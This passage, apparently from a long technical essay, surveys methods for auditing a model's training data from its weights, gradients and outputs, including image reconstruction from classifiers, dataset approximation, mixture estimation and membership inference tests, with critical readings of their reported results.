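Developers rarely save gradients, but they do keep the weights, which training computes from gradients. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) recovered dozens of training images from the final weights alone of a small image classifier.

### Solving for the examples in a small classifier

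The classifiers sorted pictures into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. Each network's output was a single number whose sign gave the class. If such a network classifies every training example correctly and training continues for long enough, the weights keep growing but their proportions settle. Earlier theoretical work had proved that, in many ReLU networks, the settled weights satisfy this equation (apart from their overall scale):

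final weights = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + λ₃y₃g₃ + …

Here g₁ is the gradient of the network's output on the first training example, y₁ is that example's label (+1 or −1), and λ₁ is an unknown nonnegative number. For a single example, the gradient of the loss differs from the gradient of the output only by a scalar factor.

A very simple classifier multiplies two input values by two weights and adds the results, so the gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose the training examples are (1, 1), labelled +1, and (−1, 1), labelled −1, and the weights settle in the proportions (1, 0). The outputs are then 1 and −1, and the weights equal 0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (−1, 1), so both λs are 0.5. A third example, (5, 0), labelled +1, would have a λ of zero and change nothing, because its output of 5 is far from the boundary between the classes.

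Only the examples closest to the boundary have a λ above zero, and the equation can recover only those. The image an auditor is looking for may not be among them.

To solve the equation, a search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels and the λs until the sum comes close to the observed weights. Each weight supplies one equation, so a network with about 4 million weights supplies more equations than there are unknown pixel values in 500 CIFAR-10 images, which have about 1.5 million.

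Haim and colleagues recovered training images from the weights of networks trained on 50 and on 500 images. The recovered images were slightly noisy but very similar to the originals. For the set of 500, they ran 100 searches that each produced 1,000 candidates, then picked the best by comparing them with the true training images. This is good evidence that the weights contained the images, but an auditor without the originals couldn't have made that selection. The training was also unusual, because it ran for a million passes through the data and the first layer started from extremely small weights.

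### Extensions to other classifiers

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) showed that training images can be reconstructed without small starting weights. Networks with standard starting weights had yielded no images, but many did once training included weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When training settles, the shrinkage and the gradients must cancel out, so the weights are again a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples.

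Without weight decay, the one-weight model trained on x = 3 and y = 9 settles at w = 3, where the gradient is zero. If weight decay adds a pull of 2 × w towards zero, the weight settles at 2.7 instead, where the example's gradient of −5.4 balances the pull of 5.4. The example still has a nonzero gradient at the end of training, and the final weight depends on it.

This version of the equation works for many loss functions, and Buzaglo and colleagues used it to recover images from a small convolutional network, where the original method had failed. They also extended the original equation to more than two classes. They recovered 101 of 500 images in ten classes with an SSIM of at least 0.4, compared with 40 of 500 images in two classes. More classes mean more decision boundaries, so more examples lie close to a boundary. In their largest test, which used 5,000 images and a network with 10,000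 neurons per layer, they recovered some of the images, but at lower quality.

Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) added a step to recover larger pictures in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They studied a common setup in which developers feed photographs through a big pre-trained network and train only a small classifier on its output, which in their tests was a list of 768 numbers per image. They recovered those lists from the classifier's weights and then searched for photographs that would produce them, which took about half an hour per image. The classifiers had learned from only 100 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but most of them classified over 95% of new photographs correctly. Many recovered pictures clearly resembled a training image in content. They also grouped similar candidates from many runs to find good ones without the originals,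 which an auditor could do too.

*ImpMIA*, which adapts the equation to test known candidates, reviews earlier attacks and describes this whole line of work as limited to simple models and at most a few thousand examples (*ImpMIA*, 2025).

### Different datasets can produce the same weights

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. In the two-weight classifier, the example (1, 1) contributes 0.5 × (1, 1) to the final weights. The examples (1, 3) and (1, −1), with a λ of 0.25 each, together contribute the same amount. Both have an output of 1, so they lie as close to the boundary as the original. The same is true of (1, 101) and (1, −99), which are very different from the original example.

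*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same kind of split works in two-layer ReLU networks, provided the new points activate the same neurons and fall in the same class. One can also merge two examples into one. If the training data leave some direction of the input space unused, as handwritten digits do because some pixels are always black, false datasets arbitrarily far from the true one can satisfy the equation exactly.

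Searches do reach such false solutions. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial examples and started the search at different distances from the origin. All the runs fitted the weights about equally well, but the recovered examples were further from the true ones when the search started at the wrong distance. In a test on CIFAR-10, they shifted every pixel value before training but did not adjust the search. With a shift of 0.5, the search recovered only vague likenesses of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it recovered nothing recognisable. Some results looked like averages of several training images.

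An auditor usually knows the normal range of pixel values, so a developer would have to hide such a shift deliberately. But a good fit to the weights wouldn't show that a recovered image is real. Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved recovery, while Refael and colleagues argue that it leaves more room for false solutions. Both could be right, since the earlier searches started from values in the correct range.

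Two proofs from 2026 show that the weights can determine the data, but only under conditions far from practice. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, study two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. With a power of one or two, the equation determines only combined totals, much as Wang and colleagues found for single gradients. With a power of three or more, it almost always determines every example near the boundary, provided the examples are independent and of equal length and the layer is wide enough. For a power of three, the required width, which the paper calls moderate, is at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, where d is the number of input values, or about 4.7 million neurons for a CIFAR-10 image. The networks in the paper's experiments had 1,000 neurons per layer and were trained on 100 to 500 images.

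Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, assume the observer also has the starting weights and can use the difference between them and the finished weights. For networks that train only their last layer, they prove that a perfect search approximately recovers every example if the layer is wide enough. Their examples all have a known length, which rules out moving points far away as in the splits above. The required width grows at least with the fourth power of the number of examples, and for 100 examples that factor alone is 100 million.

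### How much of its training data can a model store?

A language model can also store a far smaller share of its training data than these small classifiers can. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* by training models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight.

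At that rate, the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, can store about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. That is about 0.004 bits for each of its 5.93 trillion training tokens. Even if good prediction could compress the training text to 3 bits per token (an assumption for this estimate), the text would take up about 18 trillion bits, roughly 700 times what the weights can store. No method could therefore recover all of the text from the weights.

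However, the storage limit doesn't rule out recovering a small fine-tuning set. In one set of experiments described below, the fine-tuning data are 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens each, or at most 640,000 tokens in total. Storing that many tokens without compression, at about 17 bits each, takes about 11 million bits, and a model with a billion weights could store about 330 times as much. This doesn't show that anyone can recover the data.

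The limit also applies only to the training data as a whole. A model may store a frequently repeated passage word for word while retaining almost nothing specific about most others. Prompting can sometimes extract such passages. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, obtained hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, some with names and phone numbers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which sometimes made it print training text instead. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. Unlike solving for the examples, prompting works on large models and needs only their answers. But the auditor has to find the passage in another source to confirm that the model didn't invent it, and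 failing to extract a document is little evidence that the developer didn't use it.

### Finding documents that would have had a similar effect

An auditor with two checkpoints can focus on the data used between them. If a checkpoint includes Adam's running mean of gradients, the auditor can narrow the search further, because at a common setting about 65% of that mean comes from the last ten steps. But for the smaller Olmo 3 model, ten steps cover 42 million tokens, so the mean is even harder to separate into individual texts than a single gradient is.

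Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore don't try to reconstruct the text. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for documents that would have moved the base model towards the fine-tuned one. It looks for a set of documents with a high value of:

(sum of the documents' negative gradients) · (final weights − base weights)

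The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a large number when the two lists point the same way. The gradients are negative because training moves the weights against them. (The formula in the paper leaves out the minus sign.)

Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1). Documents A and B are near copies whose negative gradients are both (4, 1), and document C's is (0.5, 4). A and B score 5 each and C scores 4.5, so picking the two highest scores gives A and B, whose sum, (8, 2), points well away from (1, 1). A and C add up to (4.5, 5), which points almost exactly in the right direction. SELECT handles this by adding one document at a time and taking the running total into account. The difference is large in practice. On the news classification task AG News, a model trained on the documents with the highest individual scores reached only 48% accuracy,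 worse than with a random selection.

To save compute, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradient, compressed to 4,096 numbers. It calculates gradients at several points on a straight line between the two models, in place of the missing checkpoints. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 documents from a pool of 10,000, trained a new model on them and compared it with the original fine-tuned model. For the classification tasks, which used GPT-2 Medium and a pool of Wikipedia passages, the table shows accuracy. For the Llama models, it shows perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

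| Task | Random documents | Most predictable documents | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics), accuracy | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews), accuracy | 55.2% | 54.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

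SELECT closes most of the gap between random and true data on AG News and with the larger Llama model, but less than half of it on the other two classification tasks. With the smaller Llama model, choosing the most predictable text works almost as well as SELECT and doesn't need the weight difference.

The documents SELECT chooses are hardly any closer to the true training documents than random ones are. Morris and colleagues measured how far each set was in meaning from the true documents. For Llama-3.2-3B, the distance was 1.331 for random documents and 1.329 for SELECT's choices. In a separate test, replacing the selected documents with true ones reduced the distance to 0.685. On AG News, the most predictable documents were slightly closer to the true data than SELECT's choices were (1.06 against 1.07), yet the model trained on them was 17 percentage points less accurate than the one trained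 on SELECT's choices.

SELECT thus finds data that work like the training data, not the data the developer used. It couldn't have found the true documents in these tests, because the pool didn't contain them. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues mixed true examples into the pool, at shares from about 10% to about 90%. The results improved as the share rose, suggesting that someone could locate leaked training data this way. But a random selection would also have contained more true examples, and the test measured accuracy and distance, not how many of the chosen documents were true examples. An auditor could use SELECT to argue that a developer probably trained on something like news articles, but not that it used a particular newspaper's archive.

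The optimizer also affects how much the weight difference reveals. In a test with the smaller Llama model, SELECT's documents gave a perplexity of 1.97 when the original developer had used stochastic gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. This fits the earlier point that Adam's steps are not scaled copies of the gradient. Weight decay made the data harder to approximate in this test, although it had helped recover images from small classifiers.

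### Estimating the proportions of a training mixture

Auditors may want to know the composition of a dataset, such as how much of it was medical text. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate these proportions from the difference between the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned model. Their method needs both models and a few labelled examples from every category in the data.

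WARP creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the base model and the fine-tuned model. At each one, it calculates how strongly each labelled example would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and averages the results by category. A category that made up more of the training data should usually score higher. A formula can turn the scores into proportions, but a small neural network does better. To train this network, the auditor fine-tunes many copies of the base model on mixtures with known proportions.

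Huang and colleagues tested this on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples for each of four datasets. The error is the average difference between the estimated and true shares. If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 45%, 33% and 22%, the error is 3.3 percentage points. The table compares the version that uses a neural network and straight-line checkpoints with two simpler approaches. One guesses equal shares, and the other counts the examples in each category that the model predicts much better after fine-tuning.

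| Data (categories) | Equal shares | Counting, BERT | WARP, BERT | Counting, GPT-2 | WARP, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sentence pairs (3) | 22.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| AG News (4) | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Yelp reviews (5) | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Yahoo questions (10) | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

WARP's average error is about a quarter lower than counting's on both models. The paper reports an improvement of 30 to 35%, which doesn't match its own results. Counting does better in four of the eight tests, and on GPT-2, WARP is only slightly better than guessing equal shares for the Yelp and Yahoo data.

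Using real checkpoints from the middle of training instead of artificial ones raised the average error from 4.7 to 7.4 points on BERT and from 10.4 to 12.1 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because real training paths are noisy, while the artificial checkpoints follow a straight line, which gives smoother scores that are easier for the small network to use.

The categories in these tests were the classes of labelled datasets, such as star ratings for reviews. It is unclear whether the method would work for the broad, overlapping categories of a large language model's training data, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. The estimated shares must also add up to 100% over the categories on the auditor's list, so if a developer secretly added a category that isn't on the list, WARP would divide that category's share among the others.

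### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

Other methods can reveal an unexpected subject without a list of categories. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) run 10,000 random web texts through the base and fine-tuned models. They subtract one model's internal values in a middle layer from the other's and average the differences for each of the first five tokens. These averages are related to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts are not.

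One way to interpret this difference is to convert it into the tokens it most resembles. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary". Another way is to add a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's internal values while it writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model then began writing something like a baking manual. Text generated this way often resembles the fine-tuning data in format and content, but the method doesn't recover actual training documents.

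Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question the original and fine-tuned models, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Compared with agents that could only question the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

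These models were easy cases because nearly all of their fine-tuning data concerned one narrow subject. Mixing ordinary text into the data removed most of the signal. A developer might do this for good reasons, such as preserving the model's general abilities, or to hide the subject.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that remains detectable under more dilution. A language model gives every possible next token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most between the base and fine-tuned models, then counts which tokens are listed most often. If "cake" keeps appearing in the lists for texts about politics and football, the fine-tuning data probably had something to do with cake, even if the word is still far too unlikely to show up in the model's answers.

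The method found more relevant tokens than the earlier one at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text for each part of fine-tuning data. An agent that received these tokens also described the fine-tuning more accurately. The auditor needs only the scores from the base and fine-tuned models, so a developer could allow the test without handing over weights. The usual public interface to a closed model wouldn't be enough, since it rarely gives scores for all tokens or access to the base model.

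When a model has learned about several subjects, the method can separate them by grouping tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents, so the scores can reveal something about the format of the data as well as its subject.

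For models with many hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. An auditor could use those tokens to decide what to investigate next, but finding nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that the developer had declared everything.

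## Can gradients show that a particular example was used in training?

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a developer trained a model on a particular example, such as a novel or an X-ray. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can be done using only the model's predictions, without access to its weights. Most later tests also rely on outputs, and the simplest checks whether the model's loss on the example is unusually low.

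An auditor with access to the weights can also calculate the candidate's gradient in the finished model, even though the developer kept no gradients from the training run.

### Why gradients on training examples are different

A training example that the model fits exactly has a gradient of zero, while an unseen example usually doesn't. Once the one-weight model has settled at a weight of 3, for instance, an unseen example with x = 2 and y = 4 has a gradient of 2 × (6 − 4) × 2 = 8. But the gradient for x = 1 and y = 3 is zero whether or not the developer used that example, so a small gradient suggests that an example was used in training but doesn't prove it.

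The length of an example's gradient is often a poor clue to whether the example was used in training a large model, since large models train on most of their pre-training examples only a few times and don't fit them exactly. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient length alone on five pre-trained models that combine images and text, and reported an AUROC between 43% and 59%, where 50% is guessing.

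GradAudit uses the gradient's direction. It relies on the hypothesis that training leaves the weights in a region where gradients on training examples are stable and point in similar directions, while gradients on other examples are noisy. It isn't obvious that this should hold. If training fully converges, the gradients on all the training examples add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. For example, a one-weight model trained on x = 1, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 3 settles at a weight of 2, where the two gradients are 2 and −2. Real training usually stops well before full convergence, so the case for GradAudit depends on how well it performs in tests.

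### How GradAudit scores a candidate

GradAudit needs some examples that the developer definitely trained on and some that the developer definitely didn't, 200 by default. It calculates each example's gradient in the model's last three layers. It then splits each layer's gradient table into rows (one per neuron) and columns (one per input value), which Zhu and colleagues call slices.

For each slice of the gradient, the method averages that slice across the known training examples. It then measures how closely each example's slice matches the average, using the cosine of the angle between them. If the average is (3, 4), a slice of (6, 8) points in the same direction and scores 1, while a slice of (4, −3) is at right angles and scores 0.

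The method discards the many slices that respond the same way to all examples. Suppose the known training examples have an average similarity of 0.5 on one slice and the unused examples 0.2. The gap of 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.1, so the method keeps the slice. If the averages on another slice are 0.42 and 0.40, it drops that slice. A candidate's score is its average similarity over the remaining slices.

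Zhu and colleagues tested GradAudit in seven settings, each with 1,000 examples used in training and 1,000 that were not. PMC-OA, ROCO and MedTrinity contain medical images with text, COCO contains everyday photographs with captions, and FashionGen contains product photographs with descriptions. The last column gives the highest AUROC among ten other tests.

| Model and stage | Training data | Comparison data | GradAudit AUROC | Detected at 5% false positives | Best other AUROC |
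|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, pre-training | PMC-OA | ROCO | 66.5% | 23.8% | 60.9% |
| PubmedCLIP, pre-training | ROCO | ROCO | 81.0% | 26.3% | 61.6% |
| BLIP-ITM, pre-training | COCO | COCO | 87.2% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-Med, pre-training | PMC-OA | ROCO | 66.1% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2, pre-training | COCO | COCO | 63.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning | MedTrinity | MedTrinity | 80.1% | 14.5% | 77.8% |
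| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning | FashionGen | FashionGen | 92.7% | 66.8% | 90.9% |

GradAudit has the highest AUROC in every row, but the size of its lead varies a lot. Its 92.7% on FashionGen is the least impressive result, because plain loss scored 90.9% there. That was an easy case, in which the model trained on each of 1,000 examples five times. The best evidence for using gradients comes from PubmedCLIP and BLIP-ITM, where no other test scored above 62%.

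Even the BLIP-ITM result may be somewhat inflated, since Zhu and colleagues tuned the number of layers and the gap threshold on that same model. For BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med, the comparison images came from a different dataset, so a test could score above 50% just by telling the two datasets apart. GradAudit still reached only about 66% on both models.

The need for known training examples is a bigger obstacle for an auditor. With 100 reference examples instead of 200, the AUROC on MedTrinity fell from 80.1% to 73.1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest using public collections that many developers are known to train on. This might work for a general web dataset, but it's less helpful if the auditor suspects that the developer secretly used one hospital's records and the auditor has no similar records that are confirmed training examples.

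### What the scores mean for an accusation

Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 image-caption pairs, and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. At the rates for BLIP-ITM, GradAudit would correctly flag 492 of those 1,000 pairs and wrongly flag 4,950 of the other 99,000, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. At the higher detection rate for FashionGen, about 12% would be right.

Lowering the false positive rate would help more than raising the detection rate. To meet the standard of Jebreel and colleagues from the first section, GradAudit would need a false positive rate below about 0.3% at the detection rate it achieved on BLIP-ITM. Zhu and colleagues report no detection rates for false positive rates below 5%. As it stands, GradAudit could help an auditor decide which examples to investigate, but a flag alone is weak evidence that an example was used in training.

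### Pairs, model size and the Studio Ghibli estimate

Zhu and colleagues tested whether GradAudit can distinguish image-caption pairs used in training from pairs whose image and caption both appeared in training, but not together. They shuffled the captions among BLIP-ITM's training images, and GradAudit separated the true pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUROC of 85.5%.

GradAudit's scores for BLIP-ITM seem to depend a little on how well the caption fits the image, but much more on whether the pair was used in training. BLIP-ITM is built to judge fit, so a high score could simply reflect a good match. If that were the main reason, unseen pairs with the right captions would also score well above shuffled ones, but GradAudit separated those two groups with an AUROC of only 61.0%.

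Detection also improved with model size. After fine-tuning on the same 1,000 MedTrinity examples, the AUROC was 80.2% for a Qwen2-VL model with 2 billion weights, 82.9% with 3 billion and 87.8% with 7 billion. But bigger models may not always be easier to audit. The two largest models in the table, LLaVA-Med and MiniGPT-v2, had two of the three lowest scores, though they also differ from the others in design and training data.

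Zhu and colleagues then applied GradAudit to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films to estimate what share of them was used to train each of three models. The estimates were 55.8% for MiniGPT-v2, 88.1% for Qwen2-VL and 91.3% for LLaVA-Med. Min-K, an output-based test that uses the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability, gave lower estimates of 51.2% for Qwen2-VL and 30.9% for LLaVA-Med. Zhu and colleagues conclude that existing tests underestimate the use of copyrighted material, especially in newer models.

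That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows which frames the models saw, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer. GradAudit's AUROC in the controlled tests was also only 63.7% for MiniGPT-v2 and 66.1% for LLaVA-Med.

The calculation has another weakness. Zhu and colleagues had no Ghibli frames that were definitely absent from the models' training data, so they compared each frame's score under its own caption with its score under a wrong one. A wrong caption may change the score of a frame the model never trained on, because the model is good at interpreting images. More capable models would probably show a larger change, which could explain why the estimates are higher for newer models. Their citation for the captioned dataset is also dated 2025, after all three models were released. If the captions were written then, none of the models can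 have trained on these exact pairs of frames and captions.

### Training the model to reconstruct a text

Auditors who have the model's weights can also train it further and see how it responds. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, called ADRA. It is based on the idea that a model may hold traces of a text that don't show up in its normal answers, and that reinforcement learning can bring them out.

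ADRA splits a candidate text in two and gives the model the first part. The model writes several continuations, and each one gets a reward based on how many words or phrases it shares with the real ending. The method then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, it measures how closely new continuations match the real ending. Texts from the training data should be easier to reconstruct.

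The procedure risks teaching the model the text it is testing for. Ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates teaches the model that text directly, and in one experiment detection got worse as fine-tuning continued. ADRA therefore mixes the real ending with endings from other candidates and rewards the model for its closest match to any of them. A variant, ADRA+, first runs a simple output-based test and gives the real ending more weight when the test suggests that the text was in the training data.

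The table compares ADRA+ with the best of six passive tests, which leave the weights unchanged. All figures are AUROCs.

| Texts and model | Comparison texts | ADRA+ | Best passive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama 2 | Later books | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Wikipedia, Qwen2 | Later versions of articles | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| Scientific papers, Olmo 3 | Later papers | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| AIME maths problems, Tulu 2 | Problems from a later year | 85.9% | 78.3% |
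| Olympiad maths problems, Tulu 2 | Random selection | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| Aya instructions, Tulu 3 | Left out of the training mix | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| WildChat conversations, Tulu 3 | Left out of the training mix | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Yin and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.7% over the previous runner-up. The average gain over the best passive test in each row of the table is about 4 percentage points. ADRA+ gains most where the comparison texts are newer than the training texts, and gains almost nothing in the last three rows.

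Dates probably aren't the whole explanation. In the last three rows, the best passive test compares the model's loss with that of a second model that hasn't had the same training. Yin and colleagues couldn't run this kind of test for the first three rows. On the olympiad problems, ADRA+ beat the best test that doesn't use a second model by 10 points. So ADRA+ may be most useful to an auditor who has no suitable model for comparison.

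### Can any of these tests prove that a developer used a document?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that gradients can't show this. To accuse a developer of training on a document, an auditor has to know how often the test would flag that document if the developer had *not* used it. The auditor could measure this directly by training the model many times without the document and counting the false flags. But outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and even if they did, retraining a large model that many times would cost far too much.

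Researchers therefore run the test on other documents that can't have been in the training data, and count how many it flags. But the rate for those documents can differ from the rate at which the test would flag the document in question if the model had been trained without it. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain poem would produce a model that predicts the poem well, while no run would produce one that predicts the comparison poems well. The measured false positive rate would be zero, but the true rate for this poem would be 50%.

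Comparison documents are also hard to choose. Articles published after a model was trained can't have been used in its training, but they mention new events and people, so their words alone can distinguish them from older articles. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that only counts words and doesn't use the language model. On a well-known benchmark of older and newer Wikipedia articles, it identified 94.7% of the supposed training articles with 5% false positives, far better than the best test that does use the model.

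An author could instead compare the published version of a text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would include Wikipedia articles and reviews that mention him. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book.

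Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag unused examples that closely resemble a training example. They describe how a developer could demonstrate this to a judge and discredit the auditor's evidence, even if the accusation was true.

The objection also applies to gradient-based tests, because a better score doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the document. It is weaker when the auditor controls the data and has the resources to retrain the model, and Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in that setting. A regulator checking a small fine-tuning run might come close to these conditions.

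### Random markers

Zhang and colleagues also propose tests with a known false positive rate. A publisher picks a marker, such as a meaningless string of characters, at random from a long list and hides it in an article before putting the article online. If a developer is later suspected of training on the article, the auditor ranks every marker on the list by how well the model predicts it.

Suppose the list has 1,000 markers and the auditor accuses the developer only if the real one ranks in the top 10. If the developer didn't use the article, the model has no connection with the publisher's random choice. Whatever the model is like, only 10 markers can be in its top 10, so the chance that the real one is among them is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, the false positive rate is at most:

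accepted ranks ÷ number of possible markers

This holds for any way of scoring the markers, so an auditor who has the model's weights could rank the markers by their gradients. The marker must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The method works only for documents that carried a marker before the developer collected them. A developer who strips hidden text from web pages might remove the marker.

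Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a slight preference for certain words chosen with a secret random key. The other is getting the model to reproduce a long, unusual passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

### What happens when researchers know the training data

Other groups have measured how well the tests work on language models whose training data they know. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that tests barely beat guessing in most settings on models with up to 12 billion weights. This was partly because the models had seen a huge dataset only a few times. Text used in training also overlaps so much with unused text that the two are hard to tell apart.

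Wang and colleagues got the same result in 2026. They took a checkpoint from the middle of training and compared texts the model had already trained on with texts used later. Developers shuffle their data, so the two groups should be alike. None of the six tests did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) had slightly more success, applying 18 tests to models of up to 32 billion weights. The best average AUROC was 68%, and curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other texts. Deliberately using mismatched comparison texts shifted some AUROCs by up to 42 percentage points.

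All these tests use fairly little compute, so one that uses more might work better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. For each text, they could compare models trained on it with models that weren't, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues say an auditor would need.

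Even so, the AUROC stayed below 70% under typical training conditions. In one experiment, half of the candidate texts were training examples, as were 713 of the 1,000 that the test scored highest. For many texts, the verdict could flip when Hayes and colleagues changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the data. Repetition made detection easier. Training a small model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUROC from 62.0% to 74.4%.

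Fine-tuning data are much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, while wrongly flagging 1% of the texts that weren't used. If the developer had used 1% of the texts being tested, about 40% of the flagged texts would be ones the developer used.

### One document or a whole collection

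An auditor may only need to show that the developer used a newspaper's archive, rather than prove that it used one particular article. Weak evidence from many documents can be combined into stronger evidence about the whole archive.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of pre-training for the version of OLMo 2 with about 1 billion weights. Before starting, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The Allen Institute's original model, trained without the inserted documents but on otherwise identical data, served as the control.

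For documents that were new to the model and used once in training, the test had an AUROC of 76.7% but detected only 3.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if 5% of the candidates were real training documents, only 17% of the documents it flagged would have been used in training. When each document type had its own threshold, the test detected 52.0% of short forum posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

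Repeated documents were also easier to detect. For scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. The trace of a single copy faded as training went on. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end of training. An auditor with a checkpoint saved soon after the developer used a document would therefore have a clearer signal than an auditor with only the final weights.

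Whole collections were much easier to detect than single examples. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false positive rate had an 80% chance of detecting real use. This result required the almost identical model for comparison, which no real auditor would have. An auditor using the public checkpoint from before this training stage would need 87 pairs, which is still a small number for a newspaper or scientific publisher.

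The pairs must be well matched, however. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted with unused forum posts, more than 99.9% of the time the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the papers. The model had become better at predicting scientific papers in general, because most of the inserted text came from such papers. Adding more documents would not correct this error. A publisher could avoid it by preparing similar documents in pairs and releasing one of each pair at random. This would work only for new material, and only if nobody quotes or discusses the released documents in other texts that the developer collects.

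These studies of pre-trained language models relied mainly on outputs, and Banaei and colleagues say that they did not test gradients. GradAudit's results on image-text models suggest that gradients can sometimes reveal more than outputs do, but we don't yet know whether this holds for a document that appeared only once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model.

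## Can a declared dataset be checked by running saved checkpoints on it?

If a developer hands over what it says is a complete list of its training data, the auditor has to decide whether the list is accurate. This differs from checking a suspicion that the developer used one particular document, where the auditor usually doesn't know the rest of the training data.

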